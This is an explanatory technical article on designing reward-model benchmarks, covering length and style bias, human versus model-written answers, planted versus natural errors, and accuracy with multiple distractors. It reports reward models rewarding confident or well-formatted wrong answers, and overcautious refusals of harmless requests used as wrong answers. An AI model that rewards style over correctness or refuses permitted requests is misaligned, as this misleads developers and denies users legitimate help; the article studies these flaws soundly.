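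The scores of the two Skywork models hardly changed depending on whether people or models wrote the correct answers. Skywork-Reward-Llama's steep drop between RewardBench and RewardMATH must therefore come mainly from the wrong answers. Oasst's score, however, depends a great deal on who wrote the correct answers.

Rewriting also leaves some differences in length. GPT-4o's version of the solution for $240k$ still has only two steps. The paper prints three wrong solutions to the same problem from other models, with four, five and eight steps, so the rule that prefers the shortest answer would pick GPT-4o's version over all three.

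### Why model-written text can score higher

Length bias explains why a reward model might favour terse human solutions. A study on detecting machine-written text helps explain why other reward models score these solutions too low. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) reasoned that because developers train chat models to produce text that people prefer, often by using a reward model, the resulting text may score higher than anything people write themselves. If so, a reward model could work as a detector, because a higher score would mean that a machine was more likely to have written the text.

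Lee and colleagues tested whether an existing reward model, without further training, scores machine text higher than human text. On responses to creative writing prompts, it separated GPT-4's text from human text with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 92.8%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn machine text scores higher than a randomly drawn human one, so 50% would mean no separation. The average over news, creative writing and biomedical text was 79.0%. Three other reward models, built on Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, also tended to score machine text higher. The gap was smaller for biomedical text by experts than for essays and stories. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training may concentrate on more everyday kinds of writing.

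These tests don't show that the reward models were wrong, because nobody had judged which texts were better. GPT-4 may have written better stories than the people did. But in a mathematics benchmark, the label depends on correctness, so a preference for a model's style can lead to the wrong choice.

*ReMoDetect* mainly used an OpenAssistant reward model with about 500 million parameters. An OpenAssistant model of roughly the same size scored 4.3% on RewardBench's mathematics items, and it may be the same model. A strong preference for machine-written text would produce a score like that when the human solution is always the correct one, but so would a preference for longer answers.

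A simple model shows how the effect depends on which side the human text is on. Suppose a reward model's score has two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,m(y).$$

Here $q$ reflects the quality of the answer as the reward model judges it, $m(y)$ is 1 if a language model wrote the answer and 0 if a person did, and $b$ is the bonus for model-written text. The gap between the chosen and rejected scores is then

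$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \big[q(x,y_c)-q(x,y_r)\big] + b\,\big[m(y_c)-m(y_r)\big].$$

Suppose the bonus $b$ for model-written answers is 1.5, and that without it the reward model would correctly score the chosen answer 1.0 higher than the rejected one. If a person wrote the chosen answer and a model wrote the rejected one, the gap is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the reward model gets the item wrong. If a model wrote the chosen answer and a person wrote the rejected one, the bonus can hide a mistake. A reward model that would wrongly score the chosen answer 1.0 lower without the bonus ends up with a gap of −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the benchmark counts the item as correct. When people wrote both answers, or models wrote both, the bonus cancels out.

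A negative $b$ reverses these effects. Oasst's $b$ appears to be negative on mathematics, perhaps because human solutions are shorter. The bonus also depends on which model wrote the text. GRM-llama3-8B scored the human solution higher 89.3% of the time when the wrong answer came from the GPT-4 base model, but only 27.8% of the time when it came from the mix, which consists largely of chat models. *ReMoDetect* would predict a drop, because the base model lacks the training that makes chat models' text score highly. Some of the drop may instead be due to more convincing mistakes in the mix, since ArmoRM's accuracy also fell by 25 points with the mix and the rewrite did not raise it.

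Missing steps could lower the scores of human solutions as well. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the input to reward models choosing among sampled solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the question made little difference to the results, while replacing it with a different question did the most damage. The paper also stresses the importance of complete chains of reasoning, and concludes that reward models depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question. Models wrote all the candidates, so this is only indirect evidence about human solutions, but a reward model of this kind could easily penalize a correct proof with gaps.

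### Human solutions as a yardstick

Some developers still compare model answers with human ones when they choose a reward model. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) used the test problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Language models solved each problem, and several reward models scored their solutions against the dataset's reference solutions. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward-HF had the lowest error rate, 3.11% on the outputs of a small Llama model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had error rates above 12%, although its next version did much better. The team chose the Nemotron model to produce all the preference data for its experiments.

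An error rate of 3% may understate how often a reward model fails on wrong solutions. In a second check on 4,919 problems, the paper counts 136 errors and divides by the total number of evaluations, giving 2.76%. An error seems to require a wrong solution that scores higher than the reference, so problems that the language model solved correctly can't produce one. If it had solved 90% of the problems, the same 136 errors would mean that the reward model failed on about 28% of the wrong solutions. The comparison also mixes accuracy with any preference for or against the style of the reference solutions, and that style could change which reward model ranks first.

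### Keeping the human answer or replacing it

The main argument for replacing human answers is that reward models are rarely used to score them. In best-of-N sampling and PPO, every answer comes from the policy. A benchmark that compares human solutions with model solutions therefore tests a distinction that never arises in those uses, and it may hide a weakness that affects them. *Reward Under Attack* found that leading process reward models give high grades to answers that merely sound like careful reasoning. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the wrong solution usually has the longer explanation, so a reward model that prefers short answers could choose correctly despite the same inability to follow the logic.

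An important advantage of human answers is that their correctness doesn't depend on a language model. A model that rewrites a solution can introduce a mistake. A program can check the final result, but it can't easily check the steps in between.

Rewriting can also replace one surface cue with another, because when GPT-4o rewrites every correct solution, all the chosen answers have its style. In the nine-distractor version of the 2025 experiment, only 5.0% of the wrong answers came from GPT-4o, because it seldom got the problems wrong. A reward model that favoured GPT-4o's style could therefore do well without checking any mathematics. The GPT-4 judges may have had a similar advantage on RewardMATH, where a GPT-4 model had rewritten the correct solutions. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models used as judges recognized and preferred their own text. But the GPT-4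 judges were also among the strongest available, so their lead doesn't prove that style helped them.

A better method is to sample correct answers from the same group of models that supplies the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues did this in some of their designs, which reduced GPT-4o's share of the correct answers to 12.8%. Its share of the wrong answers in the matching set was 5.7%, so some imbalance remained. Test designers can remove this imbalance by taking both answers to a problem from the same model. This works only for problems the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it excludes the hardest ones, for which a human solution may be the only correct answer available.

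The right choice also depends on what the reward model is for. If a developer will use it to filter a training set containing both human and model answers, mixed pairs are the right test because they show whether it will reject good human answers. For best-of-N sampling or PPO, sampled answers are better, with the human solution used as the reference to check them.

### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is a length-only baseline. The builder calculates the accuracy of always choosing the shortest answer and of always choosing the longest. Each rule should be right about 50% of the time on pairs, and about 10% of the time when there are nine wrong answers and one correct one. If choosing the shortest answer is right 85% of the time, a reward model's score of 90% is weak evidence that it can judge mathematics. The same check works for the number of steps and for formatting, such as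 headings or boxed results.

A test builder can detect cues that a word count misses by replacing the human-written solutions with model-written ones, keeping the wrong answers the same, and comparing each reward model's two scores. If some models' scores rise sharply and others' fall sharply, as happened with Oasst and GRM-llama3-8B, the source of the correct answers affects the ranking.

The builder can also compare each human solution with its rewrite. Both are correct, so a reward model that responds only to correctness should not consistently score either one higher. If it scores the rewrite higher on 90% of problems, presentation strongly influences its scores. Scoring the rewrite higher may be reasonable, because many readers want the steps explained, but it would still distort a test of correctness.

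Matching the lengths of the answers removes length as a cue. RewardBench does this for one group of chat items by choosing two models whose answers have almost the same average length, 1,790 characters for the better model and 1,774 for the weaker one. Individual pairs can still differ greatly in length, so it is safer to match each pair, for example by keeping only pairs in which the two answers differ in length by less than 10%. This can discard much of the data, and with human solutions it also favours unusually long ones, which may belong to harder problems.

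Reweighting keeps more of the items. The builder calculates accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter and pairs in which it is longer, then averages the two figures. Suppose the chosen answer is shorter in 90% of pairs, and a reward model gets 98% of those right but only 30% of the others. Its ordinary accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 30 = 91.2%, but its balanced accuracy is 64%. Balanced accuracy is less precise because half its weight falls on a tenth of the items, so the smaller group must be large enough to give a stable result.

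## Choosing the wrong answers: natural errors, planted errors and style

Every test item also needs at least one wrong answer. A builder can sample answers from language models until some are wrong, which gives natural errors. If models rarely fail at the task, the builder can plant errors by telling a model to make a mistake or by having it edit a correct answer. The builder can also alter the question slightly and have a model answer the altered version. The result reads well but doesn't answer the original question.

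Natural errors resemble the mistakes a reward model has to catch in use. They take more work to collect, because someone has to sample many answers and find the wrong ones. Questions that models always answer correctly also have to be left out of the benchmark. Planting errors works for almost any question, and the builder knows in advance roughly what is wrong with each answer, but planted errors may differ from the ones models make.

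RewardBench 2 combines several of these methods. For each domain with one correct answer per item, the table gives an example of a wrong answer and the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in the published results.

| Domain | Source of the wrong answers | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | Natural errors | Leaving out the emoji that the user wanted after every sentence | 66.3% |
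| Math | Natural errors | Calling a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse | 77.6% |
| Factuality | Natural and planted errors | Inventing a "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket | 84.6% |
| Safety | Natural and planted errors | Explaining how to build a homemade tattoo gun | 96.7% |
| Focus | Answers to an altered question | Describing the environmental effects of the 1945 atomic bombings instead of the arguments for and against them | 98.4% |

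Natural errors were scarce in Safety because nearly all recent models handled the harmful requests correctly. Malik and colleagues therefore added models with weak safety training, such as dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, and used system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) to make other models comply.

Accuracy is lowest in the two domains that have only natural errors. But the domains also differ in subject matter, so a fair comparison has to vary the type of error within one domain.

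### Natural errors against planted ones

Malik and colleagues built three versions of the Factuality domain: one with wrong answers from models responding normally, one with wrong answers from models instructed to make subtle factual errors, and one with both. Reward models were least accurate on the version with only natural errors. The paper gives no scores for the three versions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

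The researchers suggest that reward models are good at noticing induced errors. One likely reason is that a model instructed to make an error has to depart from what it would normally write, and the result can be as odd as the bat-smacking bonus. The instruction may also change the answer's wording in ways that make the error easier to detect. A model responding normally, however, makes a false claim when its training has made that claim seem probable, and a reward model built on a similar language model may have the same misconception.

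A score on planted errors may overstate how well a reward model catches a policy's own mistakes. Malik and colleagues still kept planted errors because natural ones alone would have left too few items. The final mix has 213 natural cases and 269 planted ones.

### Separating substance from style

Wrong answers can also differ from correct ones in style. Benchmark builders have often saved money by taking the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, which lets a reward model succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o for both answers in most items and varies the style of each answer separately.

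In the chat domain, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer, following a prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used answer keys and software tests to pick one correct and one incorrect answer.

The safety domain has 157 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as asking how to bomb an enemy base in a video game. GPT-4o wrote the helpful answers, and the same model with an overcautious system prompt wrote the refusals that serve as wrong answers. For the 284 harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but the researchers needed an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B to write the harmful answers.

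The errors can be very small. One coding task requires rounding to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong program uses Python's built-in `round` function, which turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15. The accompanying explanation incorrectly states that the function rounds halves away from zero.

Each answer comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual output, which is detailed and uses Markdown, such as headings and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, and summarized that version to make a concise one. In the chat domain, the correct answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 without it and 40 in the concise version.

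An example about Schrödinger's cat shows why the styles matter. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and another keeps that error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48, the first wrong answer 4.47 and the second 4.66, so adding the clause raised the score by 0.19 points while correcting the physics raised it by only 0.01.

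### The three-by-three grid

With three styles for the correct answer and three for the wrong one, each item gives nine comparisons. Number the styles 1 for concise, 2 for detailed and 3 for detailed with Markdown. Let $A_{st}$ be the share of items on which the correct answer in style $s$ outscores the wrong answer in style $t$. RM-Bench then reports

$$\text{Easy}=\frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3},\qquad \text{Normal}=\frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3},\qquad \text{Hard}=\frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}.$$

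In easy comparisons, the correct answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In normal comparisons, the two answers match in style, and in hard ones, the wrong answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted. The grid below is invented, but it resembles the results of a typical classifier on chat questions.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: Markdown |
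|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 72% | 20% | 10% |
| Detailed | 92% | 74% | 30% |
| Markdown | 96% | 94% | 70% |

Easy accuracy is (92 + 96 + 94)/3 = 94%, normal accuracy is (72 + 74 + 70)/3 = 72%, and hard accuracy is (20 + 10 + 30)/3 = 20%. The overall average is 62%. This reward model would score 96% on a benchmark containing only the bottom-left comparison and 10% on one containing only the top-right comparison, although the errors are the same in both.

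A reward model that responded only to style would score 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be about 50%, the same as random guessing, so the style bias would show up in the gap between easy and hard accuracy but not in the average.

### Accuracy below chance

In the 2024 results, 13 of the 20 reward models with the highest averages had a hard accuracy below 50%. The table includes some of them, along with a lower-ranked classifier trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

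| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| InternLM2-7b-reward | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 63.5% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |

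A score this far below 50% means the reward model consistently scores the wrong answer higher when that answer is longer or better formatted. The Tulu classifier responds almost only to style. SOLAR has the opposite tendency and does best on the comparisons labelled hard. The labels "easy" and "hard" therefore fit only reward models that score long, formatted answers higher.

Good results on safety also hide weaknesses elsewhere. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had a hard accuracy of 33.9% in chat, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in mathematics. Its average over the four domains was 46.6%, so its hard accuracy on safety must have been about 93%. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ so much in content that style matters little.

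Reward models that score different qualities separately can still have this problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, and separated clearly only in safety.

Liu and colleagues also tested models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such a policy $\pi_\theta$ can still score an answer by how much more probable the answer is under it than under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before DPO training:

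$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

On each of four preference datasets, the DPO model's average accuracy was 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than that of a classifier trained on the same data. Without the reference model, the DPO models were less accurate than the classifiers. One possible reason is that a long answer has a low probability simply because it contains more tokens, and dividing by the reference probability removes much of that effect.

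The labels in RM-Bench depend on correctness, so they can conflict with what a user would want. Someone might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one wrong word to a correct 40-token summary. The hard comparisons fairly test whether a reward model puts correctness first, but when a model gets one wrong, the answer it scores higher is not always the less useful one.

### Why reward models learn style, and newer results

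Preference data can teach a reward model to favour length or tone. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe this as shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that often accompanies good answers in the training data because doing so lowers the training loss, even though the feature doesn't make an answer good. In their example, the chosen answer in the training pairs usually agrees with the user, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly and then fails on questions where the better answer disagrees.

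The Bradley-Terry loss shows how large such a bonus can become. Suppose the longer answer is chosen in 70% of training pairs, and the reward model has no other useful information. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 70% probability that people prefer the longer answer, which requires scoring it $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ points higher. When the model can detect a factual error only faintly, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, a bonus of that size determines which answer scores higher.

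Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models from 2025 on RM-Bench, all of which they had trained themselves. Three were deliberately bad. The other 14 had overall scores of 65.9% to 71.2%, close to the best results from 2024. The same 14 models scored 76.2% to 89.3% on the original RewardBench.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports hard accuracy for eight open classifiers. The table compares one from 2024 with two from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

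| Reward model | Chat | Code | Math | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 33% | 33% | 37% | 98% | 86% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 52% | 63% | 98% | 79% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 26% | 44% | 54% | 89% | 51% |

The newer model with 3 billion parameters did much better than the older one with 8 billion in chat, code and mathematics, which suggests that better training data can reduce the style bias. It still did little better than guessing in chat and code, though. None of the eight classifiers has more than 20 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well the strongest reward models of 2026 would do.

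*HARVE* and RM-Bench calculate their averages differently, so the results are not directly comparable. *HARVE* averages over all items, which gives the older model 54.7% and the newer one 69.4%. RM-Bench gives its four domains equal weight, which would give the same two models about 49% and 65%.

### Preference for text from the same base model

Style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. They collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Because reward models use different scales, they converted the scores to ranks within each prompt.

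The test didn't require the eight models to write equally well. If Llama's answers were better, all the reward models should rank them higher, so the researchers checked whether reward models built on Llama ranked them higher than the other reward models did. They found a slight but statistically significant preference of this kind for all three families. For Tulu, it extended to other models from the same line of development.

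Training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's text more than those trained on Skywork's data did. But the preference for the base model's text remained among reward models with the same training data.

This preference can make a benchmark unfair. If Llama wrote most of the correct answers and Qwen most of the wrong ones, reward models built on Llama would have an advantage. The effect largely cancels out when both answers in an item come from the same model, as does the bonus for model-written text.

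RM-Bench relies mainly on GPT-4o, so it mostly tests whether reward models can detect GPT-4o's errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards GPT-4o's style and plan to add other models. A policy built on a different model may make different errors, so it is safer to use one model within each item but vary the model between items.

Matching the answers within an item may help little on some tasks. In Factuality, Malik and colleagues compared items whose four answers came from one model with items that mixed answers from different models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. They used mixed answers in the final set.

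All four answers in Precise Instruction Following come from one model, to keep their general quality similar. If they came from different models, the label could be misleading. Suppose a user asks for the origin of the word "politics", with an emoji after every sentence. A weak model might give a poor explanation with all the emojis, while a strong model gives an excellent explanation but forgets one emoji. It isn't obvious which answer is better, yet the label would favour the weak model's.

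### Matching the answers on everything else

Newer benchmarks are designed so that the two answers differ only in the quality being tested. RewardHackBench, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *HARVE*, has 1,203 pairs, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and correct answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each correct answer to introduce one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. On average, the flawed answers have 1% more words than the correct ones.

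The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction. RewardBench had already used them in its Chat Hard section.

The eight classifiers' overall accuracy ranged from 67.5% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B to 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Results for particular flaws varied much more.

| Flaw in the rejected answer | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
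|---|---|---|
| Cites invented court cases | 34% | 98% |
| Omits one part of a legal test | 46% | 79% |
| Assigns the burden of proof to the wrong side | 87% | 100% |
| Removes necessary caveats such as "likely" | 21% | 77% |
| Answers a similar but different question (LLMBar) | 45% | 90% |
| Contains a natural error (LLMBar) | 88% | 95% |

Matching the answers' word counts didn't equalize their reward model scores. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the overconfident answer higher in nearly four-fifths of the pairs about caveats, even though removing a few words like "likely" barely changes an answer's length.

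The last row seems to contradict the finding from RewardBench 2, because here the natural errors were among the easiest to detect. This is probably because many of LLMBar's other wrong answers were designed to look better than the correct ones. Whether an error is natural or planted doesn't determine how hard it is to detect. A planted error can be easy to detect when a model was simply told to get a fact wrong, and hard when the builder targeted a known weakness of reward models.

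RewardHackBench's matching also leaves a possible style cue, because GPT-5-mini rewrote all the rejected answers in the professional part but none of the chosen ones. A reward model that scores GPT-5-mini's style higher or lower could therefore lose or gain points regardless of whether it detects the flaw. Some of the flaws are also matters of taste. In one category, the rejected answer reaches the same legal conclusion as the chosen one in heavier legal language, so the score reflects a preference for plain writing.

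Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. A classifier represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers $h$, and its last layer multiplies them by weights $w$ to get the score. The researchers took pairs in which the flawed answer had wrongly scored higher and measured how $h$ changed between the correct answer and the flawed one. They then reduced the weight on those changes:

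$$r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y),\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw.$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of $w$ that responds to the measured changes. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes that part completely, and the researchers used values from 1.1 to 2.5. Accuracy rose by an average of 21.1 points on the types of flaw they targeted.

The edit also raised RM-Mistral-7B's hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 44.4% to 65.1%. Only the last layer changed, so the model must already have represented much of the information needed to rank those answers correctly. However, the gain isn't fully independent evidence, because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing $\alpha$.

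### When the tested quality is personal

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to personal preferences. It starts from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that met these criteria and a rejected answer written to avoid them.

Human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged at least 4.84 in each subject area for meeting the personal criteria, and the rejected ones averaged no more than 1.49. Ratings for general quality were closer but not equal. In questions about society, for example, the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones averaged 4.30.

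The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash acting as a judge. GPT-5.1 scored between 65.5% and 70.9%, while InternLM2-7b-reward, a much smaller classifier, scored between 66.0% and 75.0%. When Gemini 3 Flash received each person's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent with those criteria.

In the main test, the models received no information about who was asking, so the lower scores don't measure how well a reward model adapts to a person. The models could beat 50% only where the personal criteria overlapped with what most people want, or where the two answers differed in some other way. Ma and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the overlap.

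Style may also contribute. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate chosen from rejected answers using only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". The classifiers reached 61% to 65% accuracy, which is well above chance and not far below many reward models' scores, though Ma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that style can't reliably identify the chosen answer. However, the reward models were not trained on these particular cues, and paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six classifiers by at most 2.1 points.

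Giving the reward models a person's earlier questions made their results worse on average. They did better when a separate model first used those questions to infer the person's criteria. The near-perfect scores with known criteria suggest that inferring what someone wants is harder than checking whether an answer provides it.

### Tolerance of rewording without detection of errors

A reward model can pass tests of style and still miss errors. *Reward Under Attack* examined this in two process reward models for mathematics, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people had marked the first error, and the researchers recorded how much each alteration changed the reward:

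$$\Delta R = R(\text{altered solution})-R(\text{original solution}).$$

The change in $R$ should be close to zero for a harmless rewording and strongly negative for a logical error. For Skywork, $R$ is the last step's score, which estimates the chance of success. For Qwen, which looks for the first mistake, $R$ is the lowest step score.

When GPT-4o rephrased a solution or made it wordier or shorter, the reward from both models changed by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Differences in length would probably mislead reward models of this kind less easily than they mislead many of the classifiers on RM-Bench.

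Skywork and Qwen penalized errors inconsistently. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's reward typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's usually stayed almost the same. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's reward in many cases fell by about 1 and in many others hardly changed. Skywork's reward generally fell by less, and the size of the drop varied more.

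Qwen's training may explain why it failed to detect the mismatched questions. It was trained to find faulty steps, and a correct solution to a different problem may contain none. A benchmark that tested only false assumptions would miss this weakness, while testing only mismatched questions would make Skywork look far more reliable than it is.

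## Choosing how many wrong answers to set against each correct one

RewardBench pairs each correct answer with one wrong answer, or distractor. RewardBench 2 uses three distractors in most of its domains, and RewardMATH uses nine. A reward model's one-against-k accuracy is the share of items on which it scores the correct answer above all k distractors.

Adding distractors to an item can lower this accuracy but never raise it, because the reward model can fail on each one. A reward model that scores 75% with three distractors may therefore be better than another that scores 80% with a single distractor. To compare the two, a reader needs to know how fast accuracy falls as the number of distractors grows.

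### How fast accuracy falls

If a reward model ranks a fraction $p$ of pairs correctly, the simplest estimate of its chance of ranking the correct answer above all $k$ wrong ones is $p^k$, which assumes the comparisons are independent. At 90% pairwise accuracy, this gives $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ for three wrong answers and $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ for nine.

Raising the pairwise accuracy to the power of the number of distractors usually underestimates how often the correct answer scores highest. For example, random scores give a pairwise accuracy of 50%, so the estimate for three distractors is $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$, but a random ordering of four answers puts the correct one first 25% of the time. The estimate is too low because it treats the comparisons as independent, even though the correct answer has the same score in all of them. If it beats one distractor, its score is probably high, so it will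 probably beat the next one too.

A better formula takes the shared score into account. Let $g(s)$ be the probability density of the correct answer's score, and let $F(s)$ be the probability that a distractor scores below $s$. If the correct answer scores $s$, it beats one distractor with probability $F(s)$ and all $k$ with probability $F(s)^k$, provided the distractors' scores are independent of one another. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ gives

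$$A_k=\int g(s)\,F(s)^k\,ds.$$

With $k=1$, this is the pairwise accuracy. If correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores, the integral equals $1/(k+1)$, the chance level.

Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread and with means $d$ standard deviations apart. The pairwise accuracy is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% requires $d \approx 1.81$, and the integral then gives 83% for two distractors, 78% for three and 61% for nine. A correct answer that has outscored one distractor has about a 92% chance of outscoring the second, and one that has outscored both has about a 94% chance of outscoring the third.

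| Pairwise accuracy | Three distractors: $p^k$ | Three distractors: shared score | Nine distractors: $p^k$ | Nine distractors: shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 25% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 70% | 34% | 47% | 4% | 26% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% | 13% | 40% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 39% | 61% |
| 95% | 86% | 88% | 63% | 77% |

The conversion also makes individual scores easier to interpret. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's 50.0% on Precise Instruction Following is twice the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Under the normal assumption, it corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 72%.

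### Why correcting for chance isn't enough

A common way to compare tests with different chance levels is to subtract the chance level $c$ from the accuracy $a$ and rescale the result:

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

The corrected score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect reward model, but between those extremes it still depends on the number of distractors. For the reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy, it is 0.80 with one distractor, 0.71 with three and 0.57 with nine.

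The correction for guessing would work if a reward model either recognized the correct answer with certainty or guessed at random. A model that recognized it on 80% of items and guessed on the rest would score 90% on pairs, 85% with three distractors and 82% with nine, and its corrected score would be 80% each time. Most reward models instead give somewhat higher scores to correct answers on average, and a larger set of distractors is more likely to include one with an unusually high score.

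Without assumptions about the scores, the same pairwise accuracy can go with a wide range of accuracies on items with several distractors. Accuracy on these items is lowest when the reward model never fails on two distractors in the same item, because each failure then means another item is wrong. If the model fails on 10% of distractors on average, it gets 30% of items wrong with three distractors per item and 90% wrong with nine.

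| How a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy makes errors | Three distractors | Nine distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the correct answer or guesses | 85% | 82% |
| Normal scores, with the correct answer's score shared | 78% | 61% |
| Separate tests | 73% | 39% |
| Never fails on two distractors in one item | 70% | 10% |

Real benchmarks can depart from the normal model in either direction. In RewardBench 2's triangle problem, all three wrong answers call the triangle obtuse. A reward model that misses this mistake in one answer will probably miss it in all three, so having three wrong answers may be almost the same as having one. If an item has two obviously wrong answers and one very convincing one, the result depends almost entirely on the convincing one.

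### RMB: the same benchmark in both forms

The benchmark *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has separate sets of pairs and longer lists of answers for the same kinds of task. It uses more than 3,000 prompts, mostly real user queries from WildChat, and answers from 14 language models. The prompts cover 37 scenarios that test helpfulness, such as translating or summarizing a text, and 12 that test harmlessness, such as requests for help with a crime.

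For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features of a good answer, then rated every answer from 1 to 5 by how many of these features it had. Two answers with different ratings could form a pair, but the researchers left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more to keep the test difficult. A best-of-N list has one winner and two to five lower-rated losers, and a reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. The test contains about 17,000 pairs and 3,786 lists.

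The table shows results for some of the 19 models tested. Each cell gives accuracy on pairs, then accuracy on lists.

| Model | Type | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 83.8% → 70.5% | 76.4% → 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 81.5% → 63.9% | 81.4% → 68.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | Classifier | 81.8% → 67.9% | 69.3% → 54.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 78.1% → 62.7% | 75.9% → 60.3% |
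| Starling-RM-34B | Classifier | 77.4% → 60.4% | 79.5% → 67.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge | 76.3% → 53.6% | 66.1% → 29.9% |

Accuracy fell by about 18 points on average, but the fall varied a lot between models. Classifiers lost 16.7 points on helpfulness and 15.8 on harmlessness, while generative judges lost 19.1 and 22.2.

The way judges work may explain part of this difference. A classifier gives the winner one score and uses it in every comparison. The judges in RMB compared the winner with each loser separately, so their errors are less closely linked from one loser to the next, and their results can fall faster as losers are added. Zhou and colleagues also observed that some judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies, and one such verdict is enough to fail a whole list. This could have contributed to Gemini's 29.9%, which is well below the 44%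 expected from two independent comparisons at its pairwise accuracy, although some lists have more than two losers, which would also lower the score.

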